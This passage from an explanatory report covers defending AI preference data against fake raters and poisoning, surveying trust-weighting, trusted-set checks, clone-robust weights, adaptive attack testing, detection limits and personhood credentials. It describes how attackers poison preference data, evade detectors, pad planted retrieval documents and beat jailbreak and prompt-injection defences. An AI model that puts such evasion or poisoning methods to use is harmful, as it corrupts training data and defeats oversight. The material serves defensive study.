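A company that knows which account gave each answer can judge the account as well as the answer. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, add a trust value α for each rater to the usual formula:

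P(the rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(r_A − r_B)))

The trust value plays the same role as the earlier β, but each rater has their own, and training estimates it along with the scores. A negative value reverses the rater's answers, so someone who consistently picks the worse reply provides useful information.

One simulated walking task had five raters, two reliable and three who answered at random. Replacing one random rater with a consistent adversary raised the robot's reward after 500 comparisons from 263 to 533, but the advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. On an object-sweeping task with three reliable raters and one adversary, the method succeeded about 85% of the time. One competing method succeeded about half as often, and two others almost never did.

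An adversary who lies only some of the time is harder to learn from than one who always lies. When simulated raters reversed a quarter or half of their answers at random, their trust values settled near zero or slightly above it. The method gave these raters less weight but could not extract information from their lies, because it had no way to identify which answers were lies.

The painkiller program would fare better than either of these adversaries because its ordinary answers would earn it high trust, which the model would also apply to its answers about back pain. Hosseini and colleagues leave context-dependent trust to future work.

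A rater who is honest at first and lies later benefits from the same weakness. Suppose the score gap is always 1, and a rater with a trust value of 1 gives 900 honest answers and then reverses the next 100. The share of answers that favour the higher-scoring reply falls from 73% to 68%, and the best-fitting trust value falls only to 0.78. The model would still give the lies most of the weight it gives to honest answers, and trust would reach zero only after 900 reversed answers.

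The company could calculate trust from recent answers alone, but a short record is unreliable. An honest rater who favours the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time will do so in at most half of ten answers about 10% of the time, and would then look no better than someone guessing. A longer window makes this rarer but gives the liar more time before being caught. The company can avoid having to detect the change by limiting how much any one account can contribute to a topic, which restricts the damage even a fully trusted account could do.

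Reading answers backwards also carries a risk for people with unusual views. If a sincere rater disagrees with the majority on most questions, the model may give them negative trust and count their votes in favour of replies they dislike, which is worse than ignoring them. Hosseini and colleagues warn about this and limit negative trust to cases where the raters share a common goal.

### When most of the data are fake

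As with β in the previous section, reversing the sign of every score and every trust value does not change the predicted choices. We therefore cannot tell from the data alone which group is honest and which is lying.

Hosseini and colleagues choose between these explanations by majority. Their method starts with equal scores and equal trust in every rater, so the larger group sets the direction of the first update and later updates reinforce it. The method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one adversary, and the wrong direction in every run with one reliable rater and three adversaries. Random raters had much less effect because their answers don't consistently favour either direction.

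*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) describes an attacker who copies the behaviour of the honest raters but shuffles the items. If honest raters like replies 1 to 3 and dislike 4 to 6, the fakes might do the reverse, with the same amount of disagreement and the same rate of mistakes, so that both groups are equally consistent. If the fakes are at least as numerous as the honest raters, no analysis of the ratings can show which group is real.

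In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, the company collecting the ratings assigns items to raters at random and rates a small number of items itself. Honest raters should broadly agree, so they form one large group. If at least 30% of raters are honest, at most three separate groups can be that large. The company compares each large group's ratings with its own and trusts the group that matches best.

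Two raters have rarely judged the same items, so the algorithm can't simply compare raters in pairs. It estimates which items each rater would put at the top if they had rated everything, and favours solutions in which many raters have the same list. It also makes every list the same length, so that a spammer can't gain influence by giving half of all items the highest rating.

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the company can find a set of items whose average quality is close to the best possible, with an amount of work that does not grow with the size of the crowd. In their formulas, halving the acceptable error multiplies the company's work by about four and each rater's by 16. Halving the fraction of raters who are honest multiplies each rater's work by eight but barely affects the company's.

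*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) extends the idea to many learning problems. When most of the data are untrustworthy, the learner produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. Fakes that resemble genuine data can't move the result far, and fakes that differ a lot form their own group and produce a separate candidate. The learner then uses a small set of trusted records to choose among the candidates. The number of trusted records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from two candidates to eight roughly triples it.

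For preference data, the trusted set can be small in the simplest case. Suppose two candidate preference models are exact opposites, and people agree with the correct one 60% of the time. If the company picks the model that matches more of 101 trusted answers, it will choose correctly about 98% of the time.

The same 101 answers would be useless against the painkiller program if none of them concerned back pain, because they couldn't distinguish between two candidate models that differ only on that topic. If 1% of a 1,000-answer trusted set is about back pain, only ten answers can help choose between those models. Steinhardt and colleagues' guarantee has a similar gap, because it concerns average quality and allows a few bad items through.

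*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidate estimates, so even a correct choice among them could be inaccurate. However, *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) proves that a learner with some verified data can find an accurate cut-off rule for sorting items even when most of the crowd is adversarial.

As with detectors, the people in the trusted set need to resemble the people whose preferences the company wants to learn. If most genuine users disagree with the trusted set, this method will treat those users as the fake group. The company also needs evidence from outside the data that the trusted people are real.

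### Floods of near-duplicate replies

An attacker or a careless developer can also distort a preference model by adding many similar replies. This happens because standard fitting ranks replies by their average win rate against all the others, at least when every pair has been compared equally often. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies this problem with questions such as "Describe Paris".

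Suppose one description of Paris is about romance, one about art and one about food. Romance beats art 70% of the time and food 60% of the time, and art beats food 80% of the time.

| Replies in the dataset | Average win rate for romance | Average win rate for art |
|---|---|---|
| One of each | 65% | 55% |
| Two extra copies of the food reply | 62.5% | 67.5% |

With the extra copies, art overtakes romance, although 70% of people still prefer romance to art. Art gains because it does especially well against food, and the dataset now contains three times as many food replies.

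Procaccia and colleagues limit the effect of near-duplicate replies by giving each reply a weight equal to the share of all possible replies that are closer to it than to any other reply in the dataset. Near-duplicates then split a weight instead of each getting a full one. They prove that adding a reply sufficiently similar to an existing one barely changes the scores. In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated the raters. Adding near-duplicates changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art under standard fitting, but the weighted method's scores stayed roughly the same.

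The method doesn't protect against large numbers of fake accounts, because it gives weights to replies, not raters. Four fake accounts voting on distinct replies, for example, would keep all their influence. Its proof also assumes that the recorded choices reflect what people really prefer.

The weights could even help an attacker who also controls votes. In one of the researchers' examples, adding a near-copy of an option cuts the original's weight from 0.375 to 0.025 and gives the copy a weight of 0.395. This does no harm if people judge the two alike. But if fake accounts supply most of the votes on the copy, those votes count for far more than the genuine votes on the original.

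This method gives similar replies less weight because a second copy of a reply tells the learner almost nothing new. A company should not do the same with similar raters, because a second person with the same opinion is further evidence of what people want. Giving less weight to people who agree with one another would mostly penalise popular opinions.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Main assumption | What the proof guarantees | Cost to genuine minorities | Attack that breaks it |
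|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | Bad comparisons become rarer as the data grow | A small average error, which ordinary fitting also achieves | Weakens unpopular choices | Coordinated votes on a close question |
| Keeping the best-fitting records | At most a known share is fake | A loss limited by the fake share | Discards unpopular choices | Fakes that fit better than honest answers |
| Trim-K | At most K flips, in a log-linear model | A limited change in the gradient | Ignores which reply won, but can thin out whole topics | Flips between similar replies |
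| Batch cutting | No batch exceeds the tolerance | The true reward function survives | Counts disagreement as error | Many fakes in one batch |
| Trust values | Raters are consistent, and honest ones outnumber adversaries | Scores that are correct or exactly reversed, if raters' comparisons overlap | Can count dissenters' votes backwards | Earning trust before lying |
| Groups checked against a trusted set | Honest raters broadly agree with the trusted set | Near-best average quality, even with a fake majority | Rejects groups that disagree with the trusted set | Lies on topics the trusted set doesn't cover |
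| Clone-robust weights | Genuine answers and a good measure of similarity | Near-duplicate replies barely change the scores | Little, since it doesn't judge raters | Fake votes |

Several of these methods require the company to set a tolerance for fakes. The overall fake share is a poor guide to that setting, because an attacker can concentrate fakes on a small topic. If the company raised the tolerance to 20% everywhere to cover such attacks, a method that keeps only the best-fitting records could turn an honest 60-40 split on any other topic into 75-25. The company would do less harm by setting a higher tolerance only for topics an attacker is likely to care about, such as replies that name a product, and collecting more trusted answers there.

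## How to test a defence against fake behaviour

A tolerance for fakes and a detector's threshold are both guesses about what attackers will do. Before relying on them, a company can check them by attacking its own system. The test should cover the whole defence, including the detector, its threshold and the method that fits the scores.

### The order of the tests

A reasonable procedure has six steps:

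1. Write down what the attacker knows and can spend. The painkiller program's operator might have read a description of the detector, be able to open 50 accounts, and see which ones the company closes.
2. Test the defence on new fakes from the generators it trained on.
3. Test it on fakes from generators left out of training.
4. Freeze the defence and let an attacker optimise fakes against it, within the limits set at the start.
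5. Retrain on some of the fakes that got through, then test on the others and on all the older fakes.
6. Let the attacker start again on the retrained defence, and repeat.

A defence that passes one of these tests can still fail another. Success on familiar generators may only mean that the detector has learned their quirks, as Nilforushan and colleagues found with typing and mouse movements. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) reports the same problem in text detectors. For eight of the nine detectors tested, the choice of generator mattered more than any attempt to disguise the text. Binoculars, one of the nine, had an AUC of 1.000 on text from ChatGPT and 0.430 on text from MPT, an older model. An average over several generators would hide this difference, so the company should look at the results for each generator separately.

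A generator can be new to the detector without being designed to evade it. Dgani and colleagues' 11 questions could therefore pass the third step but fail the fourth against an attacker who buys genuine answers. After retraining, a detector can also stop catching older fakes, as Dalvi and colleagues' spam filters did.

### Letting the attacker go last

Testing against an adaptive attacker is easy to do badly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined 13 published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. By then nearly all such defences had been tested against an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and hardly any in 2017. The researchers still got past all 13, and most turned out to add no protection.

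A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have beaten every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of test can't be automated, because someone has to study each defence and find its weaknesses.

The same thing has happened with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model reads). Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Four of the 12 were detectors. An attacker who could see the detector's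 score after each attempt succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

These rates don't carry over to preference data, where an attacker usually sees only whether an account stays open. But they are a good reason to distrust a near-zero figure measured on a fixed set of fakes.

Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. When testing a defence against fake behaviour, it makes sense to allow plenty of computing time but limit accounts and paid human help, which are harder for a real attacker to get. The company should also have people try to break the defence. On a subset of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested, automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

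If the attack fails, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that flaws in the testing tools can invalidate a robustness result. To check its attack, a company can at least run it on an older detector that the attack should beat, and see whether a larger budget gets more fakes through. Even then, a failed attack can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it.

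Outsiders may not find the weakness either, and a defence may remain unbroken only because nobody has seriously attacked it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks later broke more than 50 published defences, but predicts fewer such tests on language models because the tests cost much more to run.

### Why a high AUC can mislead

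AUC measures how well a detector ranks records, but a company has to choose a threshold and remove whatever scores above it. Suppose genuine records score below 0.4, fakes score about 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. The AUC is 1 and the company catches every fake. If an attacker brings the fakes' scores down to 0.45, the AUC is still 1 but the company catches none.

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested filters that screen planted documents out of the material a chatbot looks up. They padded planted medical documents with shuffled filler words until they were as long as genuine ones. Before the padding, one detector missed none of the planted documents. Afterwards it missed 98.6% at the threshold in use, although its AUC was 0.953. When they reset the threshold to allow 5% false positives, it missed 32.1%. They also surveyed 21 published evaluations of such defences,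 and 12 gave no false positive rate for the threshold in use.

AUC can rise while detection gets worse. Shill and Nandi tested nine detectors on AI-written text that another program had paraphrased. AUC rose for five of them, yet all nine caught less of the AI text at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human text. For Binoculars, AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while the share of AI text caught fell from 74% to 68%. Paraphrasing had made the AI text's scores more alike, so more of them were above a typical human score but fewer were above the strict threshold.

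AUC also doesn't reflect how rare fakes are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 records are fake, and the detector catches 95% of fakes with a 5% false positive rate. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine records, so only 95 of the 590 flagged records, or 16%, are fake. On a test set with equal numbers of fake and genuine records, 95% of its flags would be correct. The false positive rate would have to be just under 1% for half of the flags to be correct when 1% of the data is fake. Judging a detector without considering how rare fakes are is an example of what security researchers call base-rate neglect, one of ten pitfalls that *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes as widespread, even in papers at top conferences.

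The harm from false positives depends on what the company does with a flag. If it only leaves flagged records out of training, it loses 5% of its genuine data, which does little harm as long as the loss doesn't favour one side. If it dismisses the flagged raters, more than four in five of those dismissed have done nothing wrong.

### Measuring what the model learned

A detection rate doesn't show whether the preference model learns the right ranking. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and 30% of the data are fakes that all choose B. Out of 1,000 records, 420 are genuine votes for A, 280 are genuine votes for B, and 300 are fake votes for B. A filter wrongly removes 5% of the genuine votes for each reply.

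| Situation | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 420 | 580 | 42% |
| Filter catches 90% of fakes | 399 | 296 | 57% |
| Attacker adapts, and the filter catches 20% | 399 | 506 | 44% |

The filter puts A correctly ahead of B until the attacker adapts, and then B leads again. The filter has to catch about 56% of the fake votes to keep A ahead. Catching half would remove 150 of them, but B would still lead by 416 to 399.

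A lower detection rate can also be harmless. *ShieldRAG* (2026) tests a defence for chatbots that look up documents, against an attacker who knows the filter's thresholds and keeps rewriting planted documents to get past it. The average number of planted documents that survived the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 per question. But past a certain number of rewriting attempts, the accuracy of the final answers changed little, even though more documents got through.

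For preference data, the company can measure the outcome by training four preference models: one on genuine records alone, one on genuine records mixed with fakes, one on that mixture after filtering, and one on the genuine records after filtering. If the defence works, the model trained on the filtered mixture will rank replies much like the model trained on genuine records alone. The model trained on filtered genuine records shows the filter's effect when there is no attack, including whether it tends to remove one side's supporters more often than the other's.

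The comparison has to include the questions the attacker cares about, because general chat scores can miss a targeted attack, as they did for Shi and colleagues. The company would have to look at replies about back pain to catch the painkiller program.

Preference models can be small enough to train several times, unlike the largest chatbots. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a rigorous poisoning test needs training runs with and without the poisoned data, and that one run can cost millions of dollars. A company will probably have to test a defence on smaller models and assume that the result holds for larger ones.

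### What zero misses show

The 2,299 sessions in which Choudhary and colleagues missed no browser agents don't show that the true miss rate is zero. If the true rate is m and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n sessions is

(1 − m)^n

This chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, which is 0.13% for 2,299 sessions. The result therefore rules out a miss rate above about 0.13%, with 95% confidence, but only for further sessions from the same mix of generators.

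The paper's 22,990 predictions come from rerunning the same sessions with new random seeds, so dividing 3 by 22,990 would give a limit, 0.013%, that is ten times too low. A seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as which records go into the training set. The reruns show that the result didn't depend on one lucky training run, but they add no new sessions. Even 0.13% is probably too low, because sessions that share one language model, one automation tool and ten tasks are not fully independent. For the 524 sessions that replayed human mouse movements, the limit is 0.57%.

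The same formula applies to false positives. The detection tool in Gordon and colleagues' survey study flagged none of 124 surveys completed by people, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 2.4%. On most platforms it flagged at most 1% of responses, so all of those flags could have been false positives.

A detector can also avoid misses by flagging everybody. Choudhary and colleagues searched for the smallest set of features that caught every agent, and found that a single measure of how straight the cursor's path is was enough. But the detector trained on that feature labelled every case "agent", and two thirds of its flags were wrong.

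### Differences that have nothing to do with being human

The human and fake records in a test often differ in ways that they would not in practice. Choudhary and colleagues' human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, while their agents filled in forms, logged in and scrolled through pages. A detector could have scored well by labelling any record that included typing as an agent's.

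The researchers checked for this by removing every feature that depended on the task. The detectors still caught every agent, so they didn't need those features. But people may move and click differently when they solve a puzzle than when they fill in a form, so recording people doing the same ten tasks as the agents would be a more convincing test.

If a very simple rule works almost as well as the detector, the test data may be flawed. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays and Schutzman (2023) studied collections of Twitter accounts that researchers use to test bot detectors. On most of the collections, short decision rules that used a few features came close to the best detectors. Detectors trained on some collections also did poorly on others. Hays and Schutzman attribute the high scores to how researchers had gathered and labelled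 each collection. In one set of planted documents that Kumar and Sahaym examined, word count alone gave an AUC of 0.999.

Kumar and Sahaym also show how to test a suspected clue by removing it and leaving everything else unchanged. In a widely used attack, the planted documents begin with the exact question whose answer the attacker wants to influence. Deleting that question raised one published filter's miss rate from 19.1% to 76.3%, and 93% of the shortened documents still came up when someone asked the question.

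It also helps to treat the genuine and fake data alike. When Shill and Nandi inserted invisible characters into AI-written text, one detector's AUC appeared to rise from 0.752 to 0.996. When they inserted the same characters into the human text as well, the AUC was 0.576, and the detector flagged 98% of the human documents. It had been reacting to the characters, which a single line of code can strip out. In a test of fake raters, equal treatment means recording people and programs on the same page, with the same software and in the same weeks.

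### Uncertain labels and unequal errors

Wrong labels make a test less reliable. Shill and Nandi found that 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled as human in one ready-made evaluation set were machine-written, so a perfect detector would appear to have a false positive rate of 33% on that set. Even if only 1% of the supposedly human answers came from a chatbot, a detector that correctly flagged all of them would appear to have a false positive rate of at least 1%.

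Researchers disagree about whether to ask people if they used AI. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) calls this a weak measure because the share of people who admit using AI varies widely between platforms and falls when they expect to be judged. Xu and Malkin found the question surprisingly effective for its low cost and recommend including it. These views are compatible if admissions are reliable but denials aren't. A company could then use admissions to find examples of AI use, but it shouldn't label everyone else's answers as human.

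Researchers can label answers as real or fake more reliably by supervising people in person, using answers from before chatbots, and generating the fakes themselves. But people in a laboratory, or in 2019, may answer differently from today's raters at home.

The company should also calculate error rates separately for different groups. Liang and colleagues found that the bias against non-native English writers can be large, with false positive rates above 60% on exam essays. The length of an answer can affect error rates as much as who wrote it. When Shill and Nandi shortened texts to 50 words, one detector caught 74% of AI text instead of 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts.

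Small groups limit what a test can show. By the 3/n rule, a detector that wrongly flags nobody in a group of 60 could still have a false positive rate as high as 5% for that group. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 people, with none wrongly flagged. The same arithmetic applies when the company compares people who gave different answers.

### Human judges as a baseline

Companies often send flagged records to a person for review, so it is worth measuring how well people recognise fakes. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes how Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen tested this in conversation with a three-party Turing test. A judge chats with a person and a language model at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes decides which is the person. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, including a repeat with 15-minute conversations.

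Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. They picked Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. Without the character, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama 3.1 to 38%. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, about 23% of the time.

AUC measures how often a judge shown one human and one program correctly picks out the fake. The judges therefore had the equivalent of an AUC of about 0.27 against GPT-4.5 in character, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Scoring that far below chance means that they noticed real differences but misinterpreted them. A classifier trained on labelled conversations could, in principle, use the same differences correctly.

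In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a smaller study in Finnish, judges performed close to chance. They made the right final decision in 17 of 36 games and the wrong one in 16, and couldn't decide in the other three. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

These judges could ask whatever they liked, which a reviewer of preference data can't. A company should therefore test its reviewers on records whose origin it knows before relying on them to correct the detector's mistakes.

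Fooling people is also different from fooling a detector. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, trained classifiers to tell people from AI agents by how they move through a video game. The best classifiers were very accurate, but they could not reliably predict which agents people would find more human-like. Milani, Juliani and colleagues, in *Navigates Like Me*, later built a game agent that passed a Turing test with human judges, but this doesn't show that it would fool a classifier.

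## What behaviour alone cannot reveal, and what proof of origin adds

When a detector fails a test, the company can try to build a better one. But even the best possible detector has only behaviour to work from, so it can do little to tell fakes from people if the two behave alike.

### The ceiling on detection

The limit depends on total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If people choose reply A 60% of the time and a program chooses it 50% of the time, the distance for that choice is 0.1. A distance of 0 means the two sources behave identically, and a distance of 1 means they never produce the same behaviour.

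Any detector marks some set of behaviours as fake. By the definition of TV, the generator's output can fall in that set at most TV more often than people's behaviour does, so

fraction of fakes caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUC. Averaging the right-hand side, capped at 1, over every false positive rate from 0 to 1 gives

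AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between real and fake behaviour is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. An AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, and catching 90% of fakes with a 1% false positive rate requires a TV of at least 0.89. The true limit can be lower for some kinds of behaviour. For a single choice between two replies, the best possible AUC is 1/2 + TV/2, or 0.6 when TV is 0.2.

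The theorem doesn't establish how close today's fakes are to people. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the distance shrinks as language models improve. They found that it shrank on artificial text, where they could calculate TV exactly, and in estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. There are too many possible texts to count, so for GPT-2 they sorted words and word pieces into five groups and compared sequences of groups. Grouping can make the distance look smaller than it is, but not larger.

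That is weak evidence about current models, and even weaker evidence about preferences. Dgani and colleagues' cognitive-bias test worked about as well on newer models as on older ones, so better models don't necessarily behave more like people. But nobody had trained those models to pass as survey respondents. As Sadasivan and colleagues point out, an attacker can train a model to imitate a particular group of people.

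### More evidence from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a detector rarely has to judge a single item. Someone who wants to know whether a program runs a Twitter account can read hundreds of its posts. Small differences between human and program posts add up. If the posts are independent, the total variation distance between collections of each kind approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows.

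Suppose again that, on many similar questions, people choose A 60% of the time and the program chooses it 50% of the time, and that every choice is independent. The best detector then performs as follows.

| Choices seen from each account | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 0.998 |

In hard cases like this one, the number of choices needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the program's choices and people's. Halving that distance means collecting four times as many choices. Fewer are enough if the program sometimes does something that people never do. If it does so in 1% of its choices, a sample of 300 will include at least one example about 95% of the time.

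*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, agrees with this reply and calls the original conclusion pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of samples. Length helps less with preference data, where a record may be just one choice between two responses. Real people also differ from one another more than independent coin tosses would, so an unusual account is weaker evidence than the table implies.

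The attacker can respond by spreading the fake votes across more accounts. A program that casts 400 votes from one account is easy to catch, but casting ten votes from each of 40 accounts lowers the AUC from 0.998 to 0.67 with the same number of fake votes. The company could pool the votes from the 40 accounts if it knew they belonged together, for example because they share a device or a bank account, but a careful attacker will avoid such links.

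The company could also compare all its data with a trusted set. This might reveal that fakes are present, but not which accounts are fake, and the trusted set would have to be large. If 60% of genuine people prefer A and fakes have pulled the figure down to 58%, a trusted set of 200 people is too small to detect the difference, because its margin of error is about seven points. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 2,400 people.

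### Differences that no feasible detector can find

The ceiling applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power. Real detectors face a further limit, because some differences can take too long to find. Sadasivan and colleagues extend their theorem to language models that use pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a short starting key.

Suppose a program imitates people perfectly, except that it makes its "random" choices with a secure pseudorandom generator and a 128-bit key. It can produce at most 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) of the roughly 10^301 possible sequences of 1,000 two-option answers. Real people would almost never produce one of the program's sequences, so the total variation distance (TV) between the program's answers and theirs is close to 1.

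In theory, a detector could try every key and check whether any reproduces the account's answers. At a trillion keys per second, that would take about 10^19 years. If the cryptography is sound, no feasible method does much better. Collecting more answers would push the total variation distance even closer to 1 but would not help any detector the company could run.

### Are perfect fakes harmless?

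There is a reassuring side to all this. A fake that matches genuine behaviour perfectly may be impossible to detect, but it also seems to do no damage. If a fraction ε of the data is fake, the average of any quantity that lies between 0 and 1 shifts by at most

ε × TV

because only the fake part of the data can differ, and its average can differ by at most TV. With 10% fakes and a TV of 0.2, the share of people who seem to prefer A can be wrong by at most two percentage points. If TV is zero, the share doesn't shift at all, even when half the data is fake.

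The same reasoning applies to the pseudorandom program. Fitting a preference model is a feasible computation, so a difference that no feasible computation can detect won't much affect the scores either.

Fakes like these still make the company overconfident. If half of 1,000 records are copies of the other half, the company has evidence from 500 people but will calculate its margin of error as if it had asked 1,000. The averages remain right, and the main cost is the money spent on worthless answers.

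The bound can mislead on narrow topics if TV is measured over the whole dataset. The painkiller program's overall TV is tiny because it answers nearly every question as people do. But on the question about back pain, where 30% of honest raters choose the brand and the program always does, its TV is 0.7. With four of 70 accounts, the program can raise the brand's share on that question by about four points, from 30% to 34%. A shift of two points is enough to reverse a 51-49 split.

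A bigger problem is that the argument assumes the fakes match the whole population. An attacker has no reason to make them match. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A and the attacker copies only people who prefer B, down to their typing speed, vocabulary and answers on other subjects. If 200 of 1,000 records are fake, the 800 genuine people split 480 to 320 for A, but the fakes add 200 votes for B, which then leads by 520 to 480.

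Each of those fakes looks exactly like a real person. Any detector could at most establish that the account belongs to someone who prefers B, and a longer history would only make that more certain. A rule that flags everyone who chooses B would catch all 200 fakes and have an AUC of 0.8, well above chance, but it would also exclude 40% of the genuine population.

The company might instead discard votes for B at random until the split returned to 60-40. To do that, it would have to know that the true split is 60-40, which is what it collected the data to find out. It could estimate the split from a trusted set, but then the other votes would add no information about the split.

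A fake record can accurately reflect a real opinion and still do damage by inflating the number of people who seem to hold it. The 520 votes for B came from only 320 people and a program. To correct the count, the company needs to know how many people are behind its accounts.

### One person with many names

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models existed. In a peer-to-peer network, computers share work without a central server, and each can identify the others only by the identities they present. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur named the forging of multiple identities and proved how hard it is to prevent.

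Without a trusted authority, a computer can only test newcomers itself or rely on others to vouch for them. Douceur proves four limits on these methods, which carry over to a company that recruits raters online:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If opening an account means solving a puzzle that keeps a cheap phone busy for a minute, someone with the computing power of 1,000 phones can open 1,000 accounts in that minute.
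- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, there is no limit, because the attacker can use the same resources for one account after another.
- If q existing members can vouch for a new one, an attacker who controls q accounts can admit as many fakes as they like.
- If members don't coordinate when they check newcomers, even the weakest attacker can approach separate groups of q members in turn. With 1,000 honest members and ten vouchers required, that yields 100 identities.

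The company could try to use human attention as the scarce resource by having all its raters take a live test at the same moment, since one person can't take 40 tests at once. A language model can, so this works only as long as people can pass the test and models can't.

Learning methods that tolerate fakes also become weaker when one person can hold many identities. Douceur notes that if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities, and each attacker can create g of them, it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of bad participants. A preference model that tolerates 20% fake accounts would tolerate only about 2% dishonest people if each of them could open ten accounts.

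Douceur concludes that large systems need some central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different participant. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees that this is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but notes that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that nobody gets two certificates. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

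### Ways to prove that a person is there

A company that wants this kind of assurance can ask for a personhood credential, recruit a verified panel, or check its raters' devices.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) presents the credential as a way to tell who is real online while preserving privacy. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a design study with the same main title, describes three parties: the user, an issuer that grants the credential, and a service that accepts it. The user proves to the service that they are a real person without disclosing any personal information.

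This is possible with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Before Maria signs up as a rater with a company, an issuer could check that she is a person and doesn't already have a credential, then store one on her phone. When she signs up, her phone proves that it holds a valid credential and gives the company a code. Her code is always the same for this company but different for every other one, so the company can refuse her a second account without learning her name.

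The best-known attempt to build such a system is World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its football-sized device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that World encrypts the record so that the company can't read it, and that there is no central database of individuals. To prove their identity later, people use their phone's camera and an app that checks against the encrypted record. The technology remains controversial, though World's product chief says the whole system is open source and open to audit.

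World expanded during 2026, mostly outside AI training. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports that it sold digital tokens in July to fund the extension of its World ID to Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. In October, World announced that Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital and VanEck, were adopting the technology. Verified people get a small blue badge on Zoom calls. These uses only partly resemble the verification of raters, because a bank or a caller mainly wants to know that the right person is present, while a company learning preferences needs to know that one person isn't answering as 40 different raters.

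To build a verified panel, the company, or a firm working for it, chooses people from a list such as postal addresses, confirms who they are, and invites the same people to repeated studies. This can establish more than a credential does, because the company knows how the panel was selected and so has some idea of whom it represents, whereas an open sign-up page with an identity check proves only that each volunteer is real.

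Device attestation proves only that a message came from genuine hardware running unmodified software. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a phone or computer and vouches for it, and the device uses the key to sign a statement to that effect. Apple and Google both offer app developers a check of this kind. It would hinder an attacker who relies on a modified browser, as Nilforushan and colleagues' program did. But one person can own many phones, so it doesn't prove that each device belongs to a different person. Douceur discussed an early scheme that tied machines to keys in their hardware, and observed that it still depends on an authority, in that case the company running the scheme.

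### How the proofs fail

People can sell or rent out their proof. AlgorithmWatch found that people try to trade accounts for AI-training work, so they would probably try to trade credentials too. A face check like World's makes an outright sale harder because the buyer's face won't match, but the seller can still do the check whenever the buyer asks. Attested phones are easier to trade because they work for anyone who holds them.

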